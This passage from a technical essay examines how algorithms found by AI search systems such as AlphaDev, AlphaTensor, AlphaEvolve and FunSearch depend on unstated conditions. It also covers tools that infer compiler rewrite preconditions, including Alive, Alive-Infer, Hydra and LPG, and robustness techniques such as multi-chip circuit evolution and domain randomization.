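|---|---|---|---|
| With the first comparison | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Without it | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |

Without the first comparison, neither version sorts the values, but the human version still returns the same three numbers. AlphaDev's version loses the 1 and returns 2 twice. It loses the smallest value whenever that value is C, which is a third of the time if the values are different and in random order.

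Tests can prove an AlphaDev sorting routine correct. The routine only compares and moves values, so its behaviour depends only on their order, and testing every possible order covers every input. This isn't true of AlphaDev's other tasks. For a routine that decodes integers stored in the compact VarInt format, Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded correct answers on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. The result was about three times as fast as the human version on single values, but the format can represent far more than 80 inputs.

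The speedup from the sorting routines also depends on input size. LLVM's C++ library adopted versions of them, which made sorting up to 70% faster for five elements but only about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000.

### Matrix multiplication in different number systems

Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) report in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* that their system AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2. In this arithmetic, only the remainder after division by 2 counts, so 1 + 1 = 0.

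A method for arithmetic modulo 2 can be off by any multiple of 2 and still be correct. For example, (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*² differ by 2*ab*, so they are always equal modulo 2. In ordinary arithmetic, they are 64 and 34 when *a* = 3 and *b* = 5.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic evaluator scores the results. The system found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The method also works for real matrices, since real numbers are a special case of complex numbers. But one complex multiplication normally takes three or four real ones. If all 48 were complex, the method would need at least 144 real multiplications, more than twice the 64 in the schoolbook method.

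Later work removed this drawback. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version without complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) states that its method works in any ring (a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication) that contains an inverse of 2, so every number can be halved.

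| Method | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | Any ring |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Any ring |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| The 2026 version | 48 | Any ring with an inverse of 2 |

The last method requires halving, which is impossible modulo 2, and AlphaTensor's works only modulo 2, so the two never apply to the same numbers. Neither works directly on the wrapping integers that computers use. With eight bits, for instance, 0 and −128 both give 0 when doubled, so doubling can't be undone. A programmer who read only that multiplying 4 by 4 matrices takes 48 multiplications could easily miss these limits.

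These methods give exact results only if the arithmetic is exact. On floating-point numbers they round differently from the schoolbook method, and Fawzi and colleagues list numerical stability among the properties they did not consider.

Researchers used AlphaTensor to search for matrix multiplication methods that run fast on a particular chip, either Nvidia's V100 or Google's TPU v2. They timed the methods on matrices with 8,192 rows and columns. The methods also sped up multiplication of larger matrices, but those tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

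### FunSearch's packing rules

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately, before the sizes of later items are known. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two classic rules are Best-Fit, which chooses the fullest bin with room for the item, and First-Fit, which chooses the first bin with room.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. For bin packing, FunSearch's language model writes a function that scores the bins, and each item goes into the bin with the highest score. Even a terrible function produces a valid packing, as long as the surrounding program passes it only bins with enough room.

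One bin-packing rule found by FunSearch scores a bin by the gap the new item would leave. It gives very small gaps the highest scores, gaps of 8 or 9 the lowest, and large gaps scores in between. The training items had sizes from 20 to 100, so no later item could fit in a gap of 8, but some could fit in a gap of 30.

Suppose that two open bins have room for 40 and 62:

| Items in order of arrival | Best-Fit | FunSearch rule |
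|---|---|---|
| 32, 30, 40 | Needs a third bin | Fills both bins exactly |
| 32, 8, 62 | Fills both bins exactly | Needs a third bin |

When an item of size 32 arrives and two open bins have 40 and 62 units of space left, Best-Fit puts it in the first bin, leaving a gap of 8, while the FunSearch rule puts it in the second, leaving 30. The FunSearch rule does better if the next items are 30 and 40, but can do worse if items of size 8 arrive. The rule's benefit therefore depends on the smallest item size, which appears nowhere in its code.

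### The 2025 benchmark

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five classic packing rules with five written by language models, three from FunSearch and two from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics. The benchmark had 6,064 problems in 12 sets, which ranged in size from ten problems to 3,840 in one randomly generated set. Sim and colleagues left out two standard sets because FunSearch had trained on problems of the same kind.

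They measured how many bins a rule used beyond a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. On the kinds of problems used in training, the evolved rules won clearly. The table shows two FunSearch rules, which Sim and colleagues call FS1 (the gap-scoring rule) and FSW:

| Problems | Best-Fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform item sizes, set OR1 | 5.81% | 5.3% (FS1) |
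| Uniform item sizes, set OR4 | 4.94% | 2.47% (FS1) |
| Weibull item sizes, 1,000 items | 4.63% | 3.66% (FSW) |
| Weibull item sizes, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.37% (FSW) |
| Average over the benchmark | 5.85% | 113.21% (FSW) |

A Weibull distribution is a lopsided bell curve that often resembles item sizes in real scheduling problems. FSW was nearly perfect on 10,000 items with Weibull sizes, but on the benchmark it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. It came last on all 12 sets, including one with Weibull sizes but different parameters. The label "for Weibull-distributed items" would therefore have been too broad.

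Best-Fit came first overall and was best or tied for best on ten of the 12 sets. It lost to a rule from Evolution of Heuristics on the other Weibull set and to FunSearch's third rule on a set with bin capacities of 100 to 150.

FS1 came second overall, perhaps because it behaves much like First-Fit on most of the 12 sets rather than because it generalizes well. It gives the same score to all gaps larger than about 20 units. In nine of the sets, bins hold at least 1,000 units, so most gaps are above that limit and tie. If the program breaks ties by taking the first bin, FS1 then chooses bins much as First-Fit does.

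Sim and colleagues also retuned the numerical constants in the evolved rules. This changed the average result by at most 2.5%, and they suggest that no amount of tuning can fix such specialized rules. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they tuned the constants on the same kind of problems the rules were trained on, and tuning on the new problems might have helped more.

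Another of their experiments shows that item sizes mattered more than the order of arrival. They generated 900 new problems with sizes from 20 to 100, arranged so that each of nine rules won 100 of them. They then compared each rule with the winner on the 800 problems it had not won. FS1 came within 1% of the winner on 20% of them, FunSearch's third rule on 28%, and Best-Fit on 12%. The two evolved rules handled unfavorable orders as long as the sizes matched their training data.

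Someone who always packs the same kind of items may still be better off with an evolved rule. They would be using a specialized rule whose restriction they know. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate that a FunSearch experiment costs $800 to $1,400, which a large user could recover quickly.

### Rules for computer systems

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied AI search to 11 problems in computer systems, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve. They argue that such problems suit AI search because one can check a solution by running it on representative workloads. The argument is sound for the workloads someone has run, but whether these are representative is a separate question. The paper's text and its summary table disagree on some of the gains, so both figures appear here:

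| Task | Workloads used in the search | Held-out workloads | Gain over the comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting cheap cloud machines in one region | 30% of the recorded traces | The other 70%, scored together with the first 30% | 7% on average |
| The same in several regions | 106 traces | None described | 26% lower cost |
| Balancing the load between GPUs | Simulated loads from two text datasets | None described | 5 or 2 times faster |
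| Arranging tables for a cache | Five datasets | None described | 3 or 3.9 times faster |
| Ordering database transactions | Five benchmark traces | None described | 34% or 20% shorter schedules |

The first task concerns spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than normal ones but that the provider can take back at any moment. The evolved rule tracks how long recent spot instances have lasted and waits for a stable one if the job has time to spare. The 7% gain is an average over all traces, apparently including those used in the search. The average would still be 7% if the rule gained 14% on the traces used in the search and 4% on the rest. When Cheng and colleagues searched on a single pattern of availability, the resulting rules did worse on other workloads.

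A heuristic can also be invalid here, because the job must meet its deadline. The final rule met every deadline in the traces, but this does not guarantee that it always will. In the multi-region version, some of the more aggressive candidates accumulated delays they could not recover from.

The load-balancing task comes from language models that contain many "experts" spread over several GPUs. An older rule assigns each expert, in order of load, to the least busy GPU with a free place. The evolved rule ignores the actual loads and deals out the experts in a zigzag, from the first GPU to the last and then back. This cut rebalancing time to 3.7 milliseconds, from 19.6 in an unpublished industrial version, with equally good balance.

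The zigzag works best when the loads fall evenly from one expert to the next. With two GPUs and three experts on each, the totals are:

| Loads of the six experts | Older rule | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 11 and 10 | 11 and 10 |
| 10, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 12 and 12 | 14 and 10 |

An earlier stage of the program makes extra copies of busy experts, which evens out the loads and probably hides most of this weakness. The simulated loads came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The program could perform worse on a workload that keeps one expert much busier than the others.

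The cache task is to reorder a table before a language model reads it row by row. If a row begins with the same text as the previous one, the model can reuse stored computation. The published rule groups similar rows together, which takes time. In the paper's sketch of the evolved rule, the main step leaves the rows in their existing order and only moves matching fields to the front. The evolved rule's success on the five datasets may therefore depend on similar rows already being close together.

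The transaction rule works only if the whole batch is known in advance, a condition that Cheng and colleagues state openly. When they required a rule that works without this knowledge, the search only rediscovered the published one.

### Scheduling in Google's data centers

Google tested its AI-designed rules more thoroughly. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine with enough free processors and memory. If a machine runs out of one, the rest of the other goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a scoring rule that reduces this waste. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory:

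score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score, although Borg also takes other goals into account. For a job that needs four processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, two machines might compare as follows:

| Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.6 |

The rule picks the first machine, which would have half of each resource left. The second would have 48 gigabytes of memory left but only one processor. That would waste memory for most jobs, but not if many small jobs with large memory needs were waiting.

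AlphaEvolve searched for the rule using a simulator and historical snapshots of Google's workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google introduced it everywhere. Later measurements confirmed the simulation, with the rule recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in use for over a year. Novikov and colleagues don't give separate gains for the old and new workloads, but success in real use is better evidence than either.

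Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for a rule that decides how to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks. The team collected array shapes from real users, searched on half of them and tested on the other half. The kernels ran 23% faster on average, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The AlphaEvolve paper doesn't report a separate speedup for the held-out half.

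### Detecting a lost benefit

The Borg rule only ranks machines that can run the job, so Novikov and colleagues call its decisions "effectively correct by construction". This makes the rule safe to introduce, but it also means that nothing fails if the workload changes and the rule becomes worse than the one it replaced. The company just needs more machines to run the same jobs. This waste doesn't cause a crash or contradict a known result, as a wrong answer can, so somebody has to keep running the old rule, or simulate it, to detect the difference.

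Small gains are also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose the share of wasted resources varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the days are independent, a difference of 0.7 points would need about 400 days of data from before the change and 400 from after it to reach twice its standard error. Running both rules at the same time on similar groups of machines would be much quicker, because most of the daily variation would affect both groups.

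Bin packing has a simpler warning sign, which is a bin count far above the lower bound, and anyone can check it. But a large excess doesn't prove that the rule is bad. If each bin holds 100 units and ten items of size 60 arrive, the lower bound is six bins, but every rule needs ten because no two items fit in one bin.

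## Inferring the condition automatically

Running a packing rule on new workloads can show that it depends on an unstated condition without showing what the condition is. For compiler rewrites, tools can often infer the condition, because the original and rewritten code are both short and a solver can compare them on every input.

The task is to take a reference *f* and a replacement *g* and find a precondition *P* under which they agree. A compiler rewrites code before the program runs, so *P* can usually mention only what the compiler knows by then, chiefly the constants *C* in the code and the widths of the numbers. The weakest precondition is then

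*P(C)* is true exactly when *f(x, C)* = *g(x, C)* for every *x* on which *f* is defined

Developers may prefer a shorter, stricter precondition to the weakest one if it still covers most cases. The compiler evaluates *P* wherever the rewrite might apply, so a long formula slows compilation, and developers have to be able to read it.

### Checking a condition that somebody wrote

Alive, the tool and language from *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, leaves the choice of condition to the developer. The developer writes down the old code, the new code and an optional precondition. For each width up to 64 bits, Alive then has a solver look for an input that satisfies the precondition but breaks one of three requirements:

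- The new code must be defined wherever the old code is.
- It must not produce poison where the old code doesn't. Poison is LLVM's term for the result of an operation that broke a promise, such as an addition marked "no signed wrap" that overflowed.
- It must return the same result.

The researchers translated 334 LLVM rewrites, and eight (2.4%) failed. Six of the eight were among the 44 rewrites for multiplication, division and remainders. Each of them fails in an eight-bit case:

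| Rewrite | Stated condition | Failing case |
|---|---|---|
| −(*x* / *C*) → *x* / (−*C*) | None | *x* = −128, *C* = 1: the new code divides −128 by −1, which is undefined |
| *x* − (−*a*) → *x* + *a* | None | *x* = −1, *a* = −128: the new addition overflows |
| (*x* >> *a*) / *C* → *x* / (*C* << *a*), unsigned | None | *a* = 4, *C* = 16: the new divisor wraps to 0 |
| Remainder of *y* / (−*x*) → remainder of *y* / *x* | None | *y* = −128, *x* = −1: the new remainder is undefined |
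| *x* · *C* → *x* << log₂ *C* | *C* is a power of two | *x* = 1, *C* = −128: the new shift overflows |
| (*x* / *C*) / *D* → 0 | *C* · *D* overflows | *x* = −128, *C* = 16, *D* = 8: the right answer is −1 |
| (*x* << *a*) / *C* → *x* / (*C* / 2ᵃ) | *C* is divisible by 2ᵃ | *x* = −1, *a* = 7, *C* = −128: −1 instead of 1 |
| *x* / ((*p* << *a*) >> *b*) → *x* / (*p* << (*a* − *b*)), unsigned | *p* is a power of two, and only this division uses the divisor | *a* = 0, *b* = 1: the new code shifts by −1 |

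Four of the eight had a stated condition that was too weak, and the other four had none, which is equivalent to the condition "always". In the fifth row, −128 counts as a power of two because its bits, 10000000, also represent 128 as an unsigned number.

Six of the rewrites fail only when the most negative number is involved. At 64 bits, a random operand has that value with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so random testing would practically never find these faults.

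Getting a condition right by hand can take several attempts. *Practical Verification of Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, 2018) describes a patch from August 2014 that made one benchmark 3.8% faster. The old code tested whether *A* + *C*₁ < *C*₃ or *A* + *C*₂ < *C*₃. The new code cleared one bit of *A*, added the larger of *C*₁ and *C*₂, and compared the sum with *C*₃ once. The developer's condition was that *C*₁ and *C*₂ differ in exactly one bit.

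Alive returned the counterexample *A* = 5, *C*₁ = 3, *C*₂ = 1 and *C*₃ = 7. The old code returns true, because 5 + 1 is less than 7. The bit in which 3 and 1 differ is already 0 in 5, so the new code computes 5 + 3 = 8 and returns false. The developer's second version was also wrong. The third had a six-clause precondition and kept the whole speedup.

### Floating-point rewrites

Nötzli and Brown extended Alive to floating-point numbers in *LifeJacket*. They translated 54 rewrites from LLVM 3.7.1 and found 43 correct and eight wrong. Verification of the other three timed out. Three of the eight faults were new to LLVM's developers. The 15% error rate is much higher than the 2.4% found with Alive for other rewrites, though 54 is a small sample.

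One wrong rewrite turned 0 − (−0 − *x*) into *x*. Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, and for *x* = −0 the original returns +0 while the replacement returns −0. Dividing 1 by the result then gives plus infinity with the original and minus infinity with the replacement.

Another rewrite added two integers and then converted the sum to floating point, whereas the original code converted each integer before adding. The stated precondition ruled out overflow in the integer addition but didn't account for rounding. For example, the 16-bit format can't represent −4095, so the original code rounds it before adding 17. The replacement adds first and gets −4078, which the format represents exactly.

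### Learning a condition from examples

Alive-Infer, by Menendez and Nagarakatte, finds the precondition without a first guess from the developer:

1. Generate examples, each consisting of number widths and constants. Some are random, some use the boundary values 0, 1, −1 and the most negative number, and some come from the solver. An example passes if the old and new code agree for every *x*, and otherwise fails.
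2. Take a small sample of passing and failing examples, and try predicates in order of size until one separates the two groups. Predicates can compare constants, do arithmetic on them, and use a number's width, its logarithm or whether it is a power of two.
3. Combine the predicates with "and", "or" and "not" into a condition that accepts all passing examples and rejects all failing ones. If the predicates found so far aren't enough, go back to step 2.
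4. Have the solver look for constants that the condition wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. Add any it finds to the examples and go back to step 2. If there are none, the condition is the weakest precondition.

Take the rewrite that replaces the unsigned division *x* / *C* with a right shift by floor(log₂ *C*), the logarithm rounded down:

| *C* | Shift | *x* | *x* / *C* | Shifted *x* | Example |
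|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Passes for every *x* |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Passes for every *x* |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 3 | Passes for every *x* |
| 8 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 1 | Passes for every *x* |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 3 | Fails |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 | Fails |

Suppose the first examples are 1, 2 and 4, which pass, and 12, which fails. If the tool first tries "*C* is less than the width of *x*", which means *C* < 8 for eight-bit numbers, that condition separates the examples. The solver then finds *C* = 6, which satisfies the condition but fails at *x* = 12, where the division gives 2 and the shift gives 3. Adding 6 to the failing examples rules out *C* < 8, so the tool goes on to "*C* is a power of two", for which the solver finds no counterexample.

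If *C* = 2ᵏ, both versions drop the last *k* bits of *x*. If *C* lies strictly between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹, dividing *x* = 2ᵏ gives 0, but shifting it gives 1. This confirms that every power of two works and every other constant fails, except 0, for which the division is undefined.

Evaluating a condition can also be unsafe. A compiler that checks whether *C*₁ is divisible by *C*₂ may crash if *C*₂ is 0. Alive-Infer therefore lets predicates be "unsafe" as well as true or false, and never uses a predicate that is unsafe for a passing example.

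### How often Alive-Infer succeeds

Menendez and Nagarakatte started with 417 LLVM rewrites. Of these, 195 needed no precondition, and Alive-Infer correctly inferred "always" for them. Another 48 depended on facts or functions that the tool didn't support. That left 174 rewrites, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The researchers also took 71 optimizations found by the superoptimizer Souper and replaced the specific numbers in the original code with symbols:

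| Result | LLVM rewrites | Souper patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest precondition | 133 | 51 |
| Only a stricter one | 31 | 3 |
| None | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 174 | 71 |

The tool found about 100 of the 133 weakest preconditions within ten seconds each. In six of the ten LLVM failures, it ran out of time before it had enough predicates. In three, the solver couldn't reach a decision, and in one, the tool found no formula. A simpler program that tried whole preconditions in order of size found 114 weakest preconditions, but timed out when a precondition needed more than three predicates.

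In 73 of the 133 cases, the inferred precondition was weaker than the existing one. For example, one rewrite simplifies "*a* = *C*₁ and *a* ≠ *C*₂" to "*a* = *C*₁". The existing condition was *C*₁ < *C*₂, but *C*₁ ≠ *C*₂ is enough. Not all 73 are missed opportunities, because LLVM tries its rewrites in a fixed order and an earlier one may already handle the extra cases. Alive-Infer analyzes each rewrite in isolation, so the developer has to state any assumptions about what earlier rewrites have handled.

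The weakest precondition for one Souper pattern had seven clauses, most of them with several alternatives. The tool also produced a two-clause version that accepted 95% of the passing examples. The tool generated those examples, so real programs may contain the excluded constants more or less often.

For the 2014 patch, Alive-Infer found only a stricter condition within the time limit. That condition and the developer's six clauses each allowed some constants that the other excluded.

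### Starting from "always"

In his 2014 thesis, Lopes worked in the other direction, starting with the condition "always" and tightening it after each counterexample. His method handles rewrites of whole loops, in which placeholders stand for arbitrary statements. The conditions restrict which variables each placeholder may read or write.

One of his examples is loop unswitching. The original loop tests *B* in every round and runs statement *S*₁ if *B* is true and *S*₂ if it is false. The optimized version tests *B* once and then runs a loop that contains only *S*₁ or only *S*₂. The verifier might return a counterexample in which *B* is true in the first round and false in the second. The original then runs *S*₁ followed by *S*₂, while the optimized version runs *S*₁ twice.

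The method computes the weakest condition that rules out this counterexample, adds it to the precondition, and runs the verifier again. The final precondition requires that *B* not read the loop counter or any variable that *S*₁ or *S*₂ may write. The process always terminates if the verifier does, because there are finitely many such conditions and each counterexample eliminates some.

"Weakest" here means the weakest condition that the vocabulary can express. Swapping the statements *x* = *x* + *a* and *x* = *x* + *b* is safe, but both write *x*, so a condition about reads and writes rules out the swap. The vocabulary also cannot express that *C* is a power of two.

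### From one rewrite to a general rule

Superoptimizers often produce rewrites whose conditions are correct but far too narrow. Mukherjee and Regehr (2024), in *Hydra*, present a tool that widens them, and they illustrate it with a multiplication by 2,048:

| Step | Condition | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *y* ≠ 0 | (*y* − 42) · 2048 → (*y* − 42) << 11, for 64 bits |
| Remove what isn't needed | None | *z* · 2048 → *z* << 11, for 64 bits |
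| Shrink the numbers | None | *z* · 2 → *z* << 1, for 4 bits |
| Replace constants with symbols | None yet | *z* · *C* → *z* << log₂ *C*, wrong for many *C* |
| Find a precondition | *C* is a power of two | The same, for 4 bits |
| Extend to other widths | *C* is a power of two | The same, for any width |

Shrinking the numbers to 4 bits saves time because solvers are slow at wide multiplications and divisions. If Hydra can't prove that the 4-bit rule holds at every width, it starts again at the original width.

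Hydra can also use what the compiler has proved about run-time values. For instance, setting the lowest two bits of *x* changes nothing if they are always 1. Hydra generalizes this to any constant whose 1 bits all lie where *x* is known to have 1 bits. Alive-Infer had to leave out 41 rewrites because they relied on such facts.

Mukherjee and Regehr applied Souper's rewrites to the integer programs in the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark. The ten most frequently used rewrites matched 18,695 times before generalization, and the top ten matched 442,860 times afterwards. These counts measure how widely the rules apply, not how much faster the programs became.

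Hydra's developers collected suitable optimization requests from LLVM's issue tracker, and Hydra generalized 75% of them. When another team later ran the public version on the 40 cases from the original evaluation, it succeeded on 23 (58%). The two teams may have counted success differently, since the second also required a lower estimated cost on an x86-64 processor.

### Language models that propose preconditions

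*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes LPG, a tool from that second team in which a language model proposes the general rule and its precondition. LPG sends each proposal to the verifier Alive2, a successor to Alive. In the first stage, which replaces constants with symbols, LPG returns any counterexample to the model, which tries again. In later stages, the model is prompted to weaken the precondition further. A bad proposal wastes time, but Alive2 rejects it unless the error falls in a gap in the verifier.

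To confirm that a new precondition is weaker, LPG makes the original code's behaviour undefined wherever the precondition is false, then uses Alive2 to compare the versions with the old and new preconditions. The new precondition allows everything the old one did and more if the check succeeds from the old version to the new one but fails in reverse.

LPG generalized 90 of 102 requested LLVM optimizations. On the 81 that involved only integers, it can be compared with Hydra:

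| | LPG | Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized, out of 81 | 74 | 35 |
| Strictly more general rule, where both succeeded | 22 | 2 |

LPG weakened at least one precondition in 30 of its 90 successes and removed at least one in 13. Unlike Alive-Infer, LPG doesn't check whether a still weaker condition exists, so a precondition that is more general than Hydra's may not be the weakest possible.

For one of the optimizations, an LLVM maintainer had written, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." Liao and colleagues posted LPG's rule in the discussion, and the maintainer agreed that it was correct and general.

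LPG also handles floating-point rewrites. It generalized a rule that replaces the test 2*x* − 1 = 0 with *x* = 0.5. For an arbitrary constant, 2*x* + *C* = 0 becomes *x* = −*C*/2, and LPG added two conditions that look redundant:

- *C* · 0 must equal 0, which excludes infinities and NaN. If *C* is infinite and *x* is minus infinity, the original adds opposite infinities, gets NaN and returns false, while the new test returns true.
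- Halving *C* and doubling the result must give *C* again. If *C* is the smallest positive number in the format, half of it rounds to zero. The new test is then true for *x* = 0, although the original is false.

Most of LPG's failures involved similar details, such as signed zeros, NaNs and rounded constants. In one case the verifier didn't fully support the functions involved.

The choice of model mattered a lot. On 62 optimizations reported after the models' training data ended, the largest Qwen3 model with explicit reasoning succeeded on 53, while the smallest model without explicit reasoning succeeded on 28. These models are old as of late 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

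One of LPG's shortcuts can introduce a hidden condition. If Alive2 runs out of time, LPG halves the width of the numbers and tries again. A proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't guarantee that a rule works for 64-bit ones, as STOKE's popcntl shows. A later stage of LPG checks integer rules at each width up to 64, but only if they have no explicit conversions between widths and no constants other than 0, 1 and −1.

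### Conditions from observed runs

All these tools need a solver that can analyze the code. Daikon, which Ernst and colleagues described in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (2007), needs only a program that runs. It records the values of variables during execution, checks them against templates such as *x* ≥ *a* or *y* = *ax* + *b*, and reports the statements that were true in every run.

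This describes the tested conditions *T*, not the validity condition *V*. For the rewrite of (*x*\*2)/2 to *x*, tests on 1 to 50 could lead Daikon to report 1 ≤ *x* ≤ 50. That would be safe but exclude more than half of the 128 inputs for which the rewrite works. If Daikon reported only *x* ≥ 1, the condition would include 64 to 127, where the rewrite fails. Alive-Infer avoids both errors because it also learns from failing examples and has a solver check the result.

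Daikon's output can still be useful as a record of what the tests covered. If a kernel's tests used only non-negative inputs, a report of *x* ≥ 0 would at least prompt somebody to ask whether the kernel depends on that condition.

### Conditions the tools cannot express

A tool can infer only conditions that its predicates can describe. In the shift example with signed numbers, dividing *x* = −1 by *C* = 2 gives 0, but a right shift that preserves the sign gives −1. The shift is correct if *C* is a power of two and *x* is not negative, but Alive-Infer's preconditions can mention only constants and widths, so the best precondition it could find is *C* = 1. Hydra's facts about run-time values help only if the compiler can prove them.

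The solver's model of the machine is another limit. Alive trusts LLVM's own analyses when a precondition uses them, so an error in those analyses can invalidate a proved rewrite. LifeJacket assumes a single rounding mode and treats all NaNs as the same, and Nötzli and Brown warn that it may label some incorrect rewrites as correct. None of these models has a variable for running time, chip temperature or the order in which a GPU runs its threads.

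Even a correct precondition may not match the code that the compiler runs. Alive checks a developer's translation of a rewrite rather than the compiler's own code, and LLVM's main collection of such rewrites is more than 50,000 lines of C++. In April 2026, Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues presented work on extracting the rules from that code in a form that tools can verify (*Toward A More Declarative InstCombine*).

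Hydra and LPG handle benefit conditions much more crudely. Hydra assigns each instruction a fixed weight of one, three or five. LPG estimates how many internal operations an x86-64 processor would need to run the code, and requires the new code to need fewer than the original. Neither infers on which other processors the rewrite would still be beneficial.

A weaker precondition can stop the compiler from finishing. If one rule turns *A* into *B* and another turns *B* back into *A*, their preconditions may be all that keeps the compiler from applying the two rules in turn forever. Menendez and Nagarakatte therefore recommend checking inferred preconditions for such loops before adding them to LLVM.

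## Varying the conditions during search and testing

Tools such as Alive-Infer need a formal model. Without one, researchers can still change the operating conditions and observe what happens. Changing them during the search gives low scores to candidates that depend on one particular condition, and changing them afterwards shows where a finished result fails.

### Evolving circuits on several chips at once

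Thompson's tone discriminator worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range it was exposed to during evolution and began to fail just outside it. Thompson concluded that circuits should be evolved under a wider range of conditions. He planned to take about ten chips of the same type from separate production batches, so that they would differ as much as possible, and hold them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps. He would also vary the supply voltage. He would run each circuit on every chip and score it on its performance under all these conditions.

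The chips can work in parallel, so testing a circuit on all of them takes no longer than testing it on one. Testing on ten chips one after another would have lengthened the original run from two to three weeks to about half a year. Thompson was hopeful but not certain of success, because no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions. Ten chips, five temperatures and three voltages already make 150 combinations.

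Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried the idea with equipment he called the Evolvatron. Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* summarizes the experiment. Thompson listed seven factors that might affect the circuit: temperature, power supply, variations in manufacture, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then evolved the final population of the first experiment further on five chips held at the limits of the permitted ranges. This did not guarantee that the circuits would work elsewhere within those ranges, but a level of robustness evolved in four of five cases. The result is encouraging, but with only five cases the true success rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

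Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, returned to the same task. According to Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student slides about the experiment, they ran each circuit on four chips at once and used the lowest of the four scores. An average would have been more forgiving:

| Circuit | Scores on four chips | Average | Lowest |
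|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ranking by average score puts circuit A first, though it hardly works on the fourth chip, while ranking by lowest score puts B first. The slides describe the final circuit as almost perfect and resistant to changes in temperature, but give no measurements. In this experiment, evolution could also connect cells to a clock, which Thompson had withheld in the first experiment, so some of the robustness may have come from the clock.

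Varying the tests doesn't always produce general solutions. Gordon and Bentley describe how Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, which has 64 possible inputs. Miller and Thomson drew a new random subset of these inputs in every generation, but evolution still found no circuit that was right for all 64. A circuit that works on four chips has a good chance of working on a fifth because the chips are so similar, but a correct answer for 5 × 6 is much weaker evidence that the circuit will get 7 × 3 right.

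### Randomizing what must not matter

Designs found in simulation can depend on the simulator. Gordon and Bentley mention circuits that Koza and colleagues evolved in simulation and could not build, because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. Those circuits had also evolved at a simulated temperature of exactly 27 °C.

Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, proposed a rule for this problem. The designer lists the features of the real world that the controller needs for its task, such as the way a sensor reading rises near a wall. The simulation must include these features, with small random variations because no simulation matches reality exactly. Everything else in the simulation must vary so much between trials that no controller can rely on it.

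Suppose a robot must drive down a corridor and turn at the end. If the simulated corridor is always one meter long, a controller can score perfectly by turning after a fixed time and ignoring its sensors. If the length varies randomly between trials, that controller hits the wall in most of them, and only controllers that use the sensors score well. The simulated length doesn't have to match the real one, since no successful controller depends on a particular length.

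Roboticists use a later form of this method, called domain randomization, in which they train a neural network in simulation while varying properties such as friction, mass, lighting and color. In 2018, OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested positions. The physical hand reached a median of 13 positions in a row before failing, compared with a median of zero for a version trained without randomization.

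The robustness required much more training. OpenAI's network needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task in an unvarying simulation and about 100 years to reach the same level in the randomized one. Running many simulations in parallel reduced the 100 years to about 50 hours of real time.

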